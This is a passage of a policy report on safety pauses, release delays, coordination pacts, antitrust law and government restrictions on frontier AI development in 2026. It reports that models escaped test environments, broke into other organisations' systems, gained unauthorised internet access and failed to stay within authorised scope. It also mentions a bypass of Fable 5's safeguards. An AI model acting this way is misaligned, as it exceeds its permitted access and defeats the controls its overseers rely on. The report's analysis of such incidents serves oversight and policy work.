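One broad promise remains, Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. This has the form of an if-then commitment, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe and specifies no danger level, test or deadline. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice that safe development had become impossible, or why he would then stop.

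### The pauses and delays of 2026

In 2026, models from several leading companies got out of their test environments and in some cases broke into other organisations' systems. From August, companies announced the following pauses and delays, all on safety or security grounds.

| Date | Company | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Length | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, announced on the 18th | OpenAI | RL training on its latest models meant for deployment | Smaller runs, evaluations, other research, customer products | Security and alignment had to catch up with capability | Two weeks | Partial company pause |
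| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | As above | It wanted more evidence of alignment | Until 28 August, by its own account | Partial company pause |
| Summer, disclosed on 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments and external hacking evaluations | Releases of new models | Alignment and security needed improvement | Several weeks | Partial company pause |
| Disclosed by 15 September | Meta | Launch of a Muse model | No stop to training reported | Safety and security concerns | Not established | Release delay |
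| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | RL training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Work with less capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days | Partial company pause |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Frontier training, from 1 October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended when reported | Release delay |
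| Autumn, disclosed on 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models and full internal use of one | Limited internal use and testing | Misuse filters and internal controls needed improvement | Until the filters improve; internal limit not dated | Release delay |
| November to January | Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks | Partial company pause |

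Anthropic's summer pause and Meta's delay are the least documented. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The delay suited his argument because it suggested that companies could manage safety themselves.

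### OpenAI's training pauses

Fortune reported that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any of its development over safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety work. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. Its other reason was Astra, which it thought might be Critical.

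This was the first real test of the strictest part of OpenAI's framework, and the company's response was narrower than the halt to development it had described in 2025. It kept smaller runs going and restarted its largest on 28 August. On 1 September it formally placed Astra at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with limits on its hacking abilities. This did not necessarily break the framework, which was meant to let development continue once safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had introduced new safeguards in the meantime and judged for itself that they met that standard.

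The new safeguards may have slowed OpenAI more than the pause did. The company expected them to increase the computation needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI would complete about 17% less of that training in a year, a loss of nearly nine weeks' work. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI can buy more chips and the safeguards don't affect all of its training, but it suggests that the length of a pause can be a poor guide to how much development slows.

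The safeguards also include an if-then rule for individual training runs. Automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unlike the company's danger levels, this rule sets a deadline and requires a pause when staff are unsure what happened. Outsiders still cannot see whether staff follow it.

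OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering evaluation and internal use as well as training. It ended after 11 days, when OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start on 20 September, the date the Press Trust of India gave for the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which would make the pause 29 days long, but this is probably a misprint. Before restarting, OpenAI cut off internet access for frontier training, tested its defences and repaired the flaws it found.

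OpenAI's pause may have been only partial, though it was the widest that any company announced in 2026. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Pretraining mostly involves no tools, and in October OpenAI spoke only of resuming RL and internal use, so pretraining may have continued throughout. Some coverage gave the impression that OpenAI had stopped training its best models altogether.

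OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Anyone relying on the company's announcements could have believed that the pause lasted 33 days, three times its real length. A company that accidentally leaves a restart undisclosed for a few weeks could also do so on purpose, which makes it harder to settle a bet on a pause or check that a rival is keeping to one.

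Three days before training resumed, news came that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. New network controls could not fully address that concern, because part of the problem was the model's own behaviour.

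### Anthropic's postponed model

Press accounts of Anthropic's November announcement disagree about what the company paused. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model, which gave its researchers six more weeks. In Amodei's essay, the six-week delay applies to a different model, which Anthropic had not begun to train. The company postponed that model's pretraining from November to January, without interrupting any training run, to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", as quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

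Amodei describes the release pause separately from the training delay. Anthropic had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. It had also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also separates the two, and notes that Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months.

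Delaying a planned training run can count as a partial company pause, but it is weaker evidence of one than switching off a run already under way. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November, the last day of the month in which training was to begin. Anthropic had not published a start date that outsiders could check, and any company can say that it meant to start earlier. But Anthropic did put considerable resources into the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and said that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

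Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledges in a note to the essay that it will make up for some of the lost time, but far from all, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He still calls six weeks "substantial", because American companies are so close together and rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of a lead of that size. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay might lose roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

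Anthropic also adopted a 14-day delay after it trains each new model, during which it will not use that model for research aimed at greater capability, though safety research may go ahead. This pacing addresses the worry that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can check them. Two weeks is short, and Amodei says the period may grow.

According to Amodei, the postponement was not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred, which sets it apart from OpenAI's September pause. It was still connected with the year's events, as Anthropic's own models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests and the company had been tightening its security since the summer. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, but he has not said what would satisfy him.

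Anthropic's newly listed shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. The rise counts against the idea that investors will always punish a company for delaying a model. It doesn't prove that they reward caution, because share prices move for many reasons and AI shares had been volatile.

### What made companies pause

MTS points out that many people in AI safety had predicted that companies would never slow down unless outsiders forced them to, and calls the August pause "a strong data point against this prediction". One case is enough to disprove "never", and by December there were several. A weaker version of the prediction has not been disproved: companies will not stop all their largest training runs, or stop for long, unless somebody makes them. No company did either in 2026.

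Written promises explain little about the 2026 pauses. Only OpenAI's August pause is clearly linked to a published danger level, and even then the company stopped less than its framework had described. Anthropic had already withdrawn its general promise to pause when it paused RL environments, held back releases and postponed its next model. Its new policy did not obviously require it to postpone that model, and its rivals were free to continue. This weakens the claim that a company gains nothing by stopping alone, at least for a delay of a few weeks.

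The companies' own incidents explain more of the pauses. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's summer pause came after their models had got out of control in tests, and Meta disclosed its delay about six weeks after its Muse AI had broken into another company's systems. But not every incident led to a known pause. In September Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and no public report shows that Google paused training as a result.

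It is still unclear how a company would behave if pausing meant losing its position. The training pauses that had ended by December each lasted only weeks, while Amodei puts the usual gap between leading American developers at a few months.

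## Whether rival companies have ever paused together

As of early December 2026, no rival AI developers were known to have paused their training together. A coordinated pause requires rival companies to stop comparable training over the same period because they agreed to. For most of the time since 2023, no leading developer had announced a safety pause in its training. The most likely candidate is the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some training while their chief executives called for a slower pace.

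### The autumn of 2026, condition by condition

OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, but the training they held back was not comparable. OpenAI's September pause covered RL and may not have affected pretraining, whereas Anthropic delayed pretraining.

The dates don't overlap either, since OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and Anthropic's delay began in November. Both companies may have been holding back finished models in late November, but that would have delayed releases rather than paused training.

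There is also good evidence that the companies had no agreement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that they make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and give the September pause as their example.

On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a wider agreement to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* noted that at that point the three had published no joint text on the scope, length or aims of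 the talks. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that they were reportedly working on an industry standards body.

The summer's pauses come closer to meeting two of the conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their RL, which is comparable work, and the two pauses may have overlapped. The dates are too imprecise to be sure, because Anthropic gave none and Axios reported Altman saying as early as 30 July that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, nearly three weeks before OpenAI announced its two-week pause. But no evidence of an agreement has emerged, and each company had its own obvious reason to stop, since both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems.

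Rivals kept launching models through the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google reportedly ranks the latest, Gemini 4 Neon, first on an index of coding agents. The count deserves some caution because it comes from a site that mocks the slowdown proposals, not from Google. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. A launch is weak evidence of what a company is training that week, since the model may have been finished months before. Still, Google announced no pause, and any joint pause without Google would have left out one of the few companies able to take the lead.

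### Why agreement is hard

Axios described the AI labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting even though both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose companies A and B must each choose to pause or race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
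| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In this example, rival companies A and B each choose whether to race or pause. If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. A promise to pause doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it.

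Real companies face this choice repeatedly, so they can punish cheating. If each company pauses until it catches the other racing, and then races permanently, a company that cheats gets 5 for one round and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. With these payoffs, cheating brings no gain if the chance of a further round is always at least 50%. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, that chance must be at least about 71%. Slow detection therefore makes a pact harder to keep, and so does a belief that the next model or two will decide the race, because few rounds then remain.

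The problem changes if each company prefers a joint pause to winning, perhaps because it fears what the winner of an unrestrained race would build. Each 5 in the table then becomes a 2. A now does best to pause if B pauses, because 3 beats 2, but still does best to race if B races. Neither company is tempted to cheat, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.

How much trust it needs depends on how much a company loses by pausing alone. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B's pausing. A's expected payoff is 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should pause if *p* is above 50%. If pausing alone brings −3 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 80%. A company that sincerely wants a joint pause will then race if it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its rival will. A joint pause is also less likely with more rivals. If A has four, and each independently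 has a 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all four pause is only about 66%.

If companies would rather win than pause together, an agreement needs penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from winning. If they would rather pause together, reliable inspection could be enough. Fortune, covering the July statement by laboratory employees, described the missing tools as ones that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Such tools would help in either case.

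The companies' public statements don't reliably show whether they would pause if their rivals did. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, which implies that they would prefer a joint pause to a reckless win. But a company that intends to race also benefits if its rival pauses, so it has a strong reason to sound willing. Amodei has said that a pause is both infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz interprets Amodei's worry about authoritarian states as a worry about a pause that China does not join, and asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If Amodei would, his obstacle is the lack of assurance that the others would pause too, but if he would not, better inspection could at most bring him to agree to a slower pace.

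### What Amodei proposed in September, and what his rivals promised

By June 2026, Anthropic had announced that it would spend the coming months bringing together governments, researchers and rival companies to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work, Scientific American reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

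He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents, even if no worse behaved, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

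Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. The first is to give outside specialists, called embedded evaluators, the same access as employees so they can check a company's safety practices and report incidents, much as supervisors work inside some banks. Amodei calls this the key to verifying any promise about pace. The second is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that this is possible and verifiable. Anthropic could adopt embedded evaluators on its own, and it committed to doing so immediately.

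Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Two days later he added that "pacing" did not mean "stopping", according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also said that OpenAI already writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a training run is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

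Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk's reply, "Dario is right", commits him to nothing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he then said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would delay releases, not research. Hassabis expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but there is no report that he promised to let in evaluators. Zuckerberg did not endorse the plan and implied that the industry had no need to slow down together. The week's firmest promise was to let in evaluators, and the two companies that made it had not promised to stop or slow any particular training run.

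### A law or a pact

By 30 November, Amodei wanted Congress to set the pace of AI development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier developers, who would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model, began to use it internally, or prepared to release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

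The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its own successor. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. However fast training became, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six rounds a year of one model helping to build the next, and a 90-day wait about four. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has set itself would allow 26. None of these waits limits how much more capable each new model may be than the last.

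Amodei's pacing proposal would have an agency set capability thresholds and block training or deployment beyond them unless safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he doesn't specify where the thresholds should be. His law would let regulators stop a training run, although he regards stopping AI development as infeasible. The proposal was still an outline. In the autumn, after Anthropic's draft bill leaked, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to put them into policy language. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

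Altman and Brockman published their essay a few hours after Amodei's. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and those limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, they would ask whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

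OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a more definite proposal on 22 November for common limits that developers are "committed to not crossing" until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. do Rosario (2026) reports the proposal and Altman's endorsement in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. If several rivals signed such a pact and reached the limit before the milestone, they would all have to stop, which would be a coordinated pause. The first company to reach the limit would wait alone until the others caught up.

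Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that Pachocki announced no agreement between companies. He also didn't say where the limit should lie. He would base it partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which would be hard. On the logarithmic scale OpenAI published, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.70 and 0.68. But OpenAI measured these figures on a fixed sample of its own internal code, which outsiders can't use to test other models. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that Altman and Brockman do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a checker, the pact would give a cautious company little more confidence in its rivals than it has now.

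OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published two months after the pause letter, suggested that developers might collectively agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and that a failed test trigger a coordinated pause. Three and a half years after OpenAI's suggestion, its chief scientist was again proposing that companies agree on a limit.

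### Competition law

A pact to slow down might also be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, courts could regard a pacing agreement as an output restriction, in which competitors agree to produce less or to produce more slowly. If a court decides that the agreement's only purpose is to restrict output, it is automatically illegal, and a safety justification is unlikely to save it. Otherwise, the court weighs the agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

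A promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable is far safer legally than a promise to slow down collectively. A coordinated pause is legally dangerous because it requires companies to agree to stop. Companies also lacked official guidance, because the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

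On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some coordination would need a waiver from competition law, and the plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Even if they proved their case, it would show an agreement to slow down, not a coordinated pause.

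Whether companies need a waiver depends on what they want to do together. Lehane said that OpenAI needed none for its safety talks. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* also describes a narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, which would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and data theft by Chinese firms. As described, the bill would not cover a promise to stop training.

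Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A law like the one Amodei outlines would avoid much of the antitrust problem, since companies obeying the same statute need no agreement with each other. It would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

Competition law would also give companies that had privately agreed to stop a good reason to describe their pauses as independent, so the lack of an announced agreement proves less than it would in another industry. The pauses in the autumn of 2026 had different dates and involved different kinds of training, which is stronger evidence that the companies acted independently.

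### Whether the calls are self-serving

Critics say the large developers want rules that would protect them from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could bear the burden of regulation. It also questions the independence of METR, Amodei's example of an embedded evaluator, because a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Others read Amodei's first essay as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public that November.

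Amodei responds to the concern about start-ups by saying that his law would exempt smaller companies. This protects a newcomer until it approaches the frontier, where it would begin to threaten Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, makes roughly this complaint in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker. He says that rules for the few laboratories that can afford large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and "close the club behind them". On the other hand, a limit on the most capable models binds the leaders first and gives everyone behind them time to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would do better to ask for expensive licences than for a cap on its own progress.

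The timing only partly fits the share-sale theory. Amodei had been asking Congress to regulate AI since 2023, as The American Conservative itself notes, and Anthropic announced the delay to its next model 11 days after its shares began trading. The shares did rise on the day of the announcement. WPXI reported a rise of 15.9%, while Actualno, citing CNBC, put it at 5%.

A company can believe in a danger and profit from talking about it, and self-interest would not make its warnings false. Self-interest matters more for predicting what companies will do. If they mainly want customers, investors or protection from newcomers, they can get much of that by endorsing a slowdown and letting evaluators in, and they have little reason to then make an agreement that would require them to give up their lead.

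## What governments have stopped, and what they have refused to stop

A government can force a company to stop without first persuading the company's rivals. Since 2023 several governments have used this power on AI by taking products off the market, cutting off access to finished models, delaying data centres and restricting the supply of chips. No state is known to have forbidden a frontier training run.

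### Taking a product off the market

Italy acted first. On 30 March 2023, eight days after the date on the Future of Life Institute's letter, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets national authorities impose temporary limits of this kind. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, that it did not check users' ages, and that a recent leak had exposed some customers' details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response, then restored it on 28 April after explaining more about its use of personal data, giving people a way to object and adding an age check.

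One of the complaints concerned training, but in practice the order affected the product. OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT elsewhere, and there is no sign that it interrupted a training run. The authority was enforcing privacy law and did not claim that the model was dangerous in the way the letter's signatories feared. The case shows that a regulator can make a leading developer withdraw a product within days, but it is poor evidence of how governments would respond to a catastrophic risk.

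The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power aimed more directly at such risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk and, where necessary, to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is not known to have restricted any model in the first four months. Providers must notify it of their largest models but do not need its permission to train them, and a company that withdrew a model from Europe could keep developing it in the United States.

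### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has come closest to ordering a halt. On 12 June 2026, a few days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

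According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter, and Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the legal mechanism, an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would involve. The department cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind, or why a rule about particular countries should apply to every foreign national.

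Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department's authority to do this is doubtful. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. The bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release.

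The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay in Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

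Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the authority at least plausible, because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained what someone needed to build a cyberweapon. That argument would better support blocking dangerous answers than banning all foreign use. He also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think existing law covered such access. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

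The administration and Anthropic also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon operable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found a few minor known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

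Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, had done that evaluation. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said they did not need to.

Politics makes the episode harder to interpret. The R Street Institute, a think tank, recounts that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the administration reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. If that quarrel influenced the order, the order is weaker evidence of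 how the government would treat an equally risky model from a company it liked.

The government relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, DW reports. On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. S&P Global describes the reversal as partial, but "lifted" is more accurate because Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. Both sides had wanted a quick settlement, Anthropic because it was losing business and the government because it did not want to shake confidence in American AI.

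The government ordered only part of the suspension. Its order forbade some release within the United States, because it covered foreign nationals living there. It did not forbid Anthropic to serve American citizens, though they lost access too. A question about whether Washington would "restrict access to a frontier model" should resolve Yes, while one that required an order against all release, or against training, should resolve No. Lutnick's letter got a leading American model switched off within a few hours, which is a counterexample to the claim that a government cannot do this quickly.

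The episode also made voluntary cooperation with the American government less voluntary, because developers that saw a rival lose its best product for 18 days have good reason to take part. In June Trump had signed an executive order under which developers may choose to give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. The R Street Institute argues that the Fable 5 directive amounted to "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". At the July hearing Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

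Export law is much less suited to stopping training. A company that trains a model on its own American servers, with American staff, exports nothing. The law could still slow training indirectly through controls on model weights, the part of a model that most clearly counts as controlled technology. Rozenshtein warns that such controls would shut out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and frontier laboratories rely heavily on foreign researchers.

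### Data centres and chips

State and local governments don't control export licences, but they decide where companies may build and whether a new building may draw power. A 2025 Texas law required the state's utility regulator to set standards for connecting customers that need 75 megawatts or more, which includes most large AI data centres. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. A pause like this delays computing power that companies have planned but not yet connected. It doesn't affect chips already running, and a developer that trains its models in another state may not notice for a year or more.

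In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres that would last until Congress adopted safeguards. In April, Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop most large new data centres in the state until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Local opponents of data centres mostly worry about electricity bills, water and noise, so a local ban is weak evidence of public support for halting AI itself. Local bans could still affect training if enough places adopted them, because the largest runs need very large sites, but a few scattered bans mainly move construction elsewhere.

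The United States restricts chips on a much larger scale to hold back China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the department wanted to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in third countries, and it exempted companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect three days later, with no stated end date. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

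Other guidance from the department bases the licence requirement on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese-owned firm cannot avoid it by taking delivery abroad. But that guidance, as summarised on Mondaq, also lets legitimate data-centre operators keep using the chips they have until further notice, so the restriction applies mainly to future supply. As of late November, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s while China tried to build its own chips.

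Chip controls probably limit the size of Chinese training runs more than any safety rule does, but they don't force any Chinese developer to stop training. A developer with fewer chips can train for longer or train a smaller model. In the terms used for companies, the United States is imposing something like pacing on a rival but not on its own laboratories. Bessent was open about the purpose, telling CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

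### Laws on training

California's Senate Bill 1047 came closer than any other American bill to regulating AI training itself. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely, but not the state's approval. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. The law that California adopted a year later mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

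US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to submit the most computation-heavy models to a federal testing programme, and would fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing one without doing so. The fine applies only to release, so a company could train a model and use it internally without owing anything. The Sanders proposal would limit training only by limiting the places where companies can do it.

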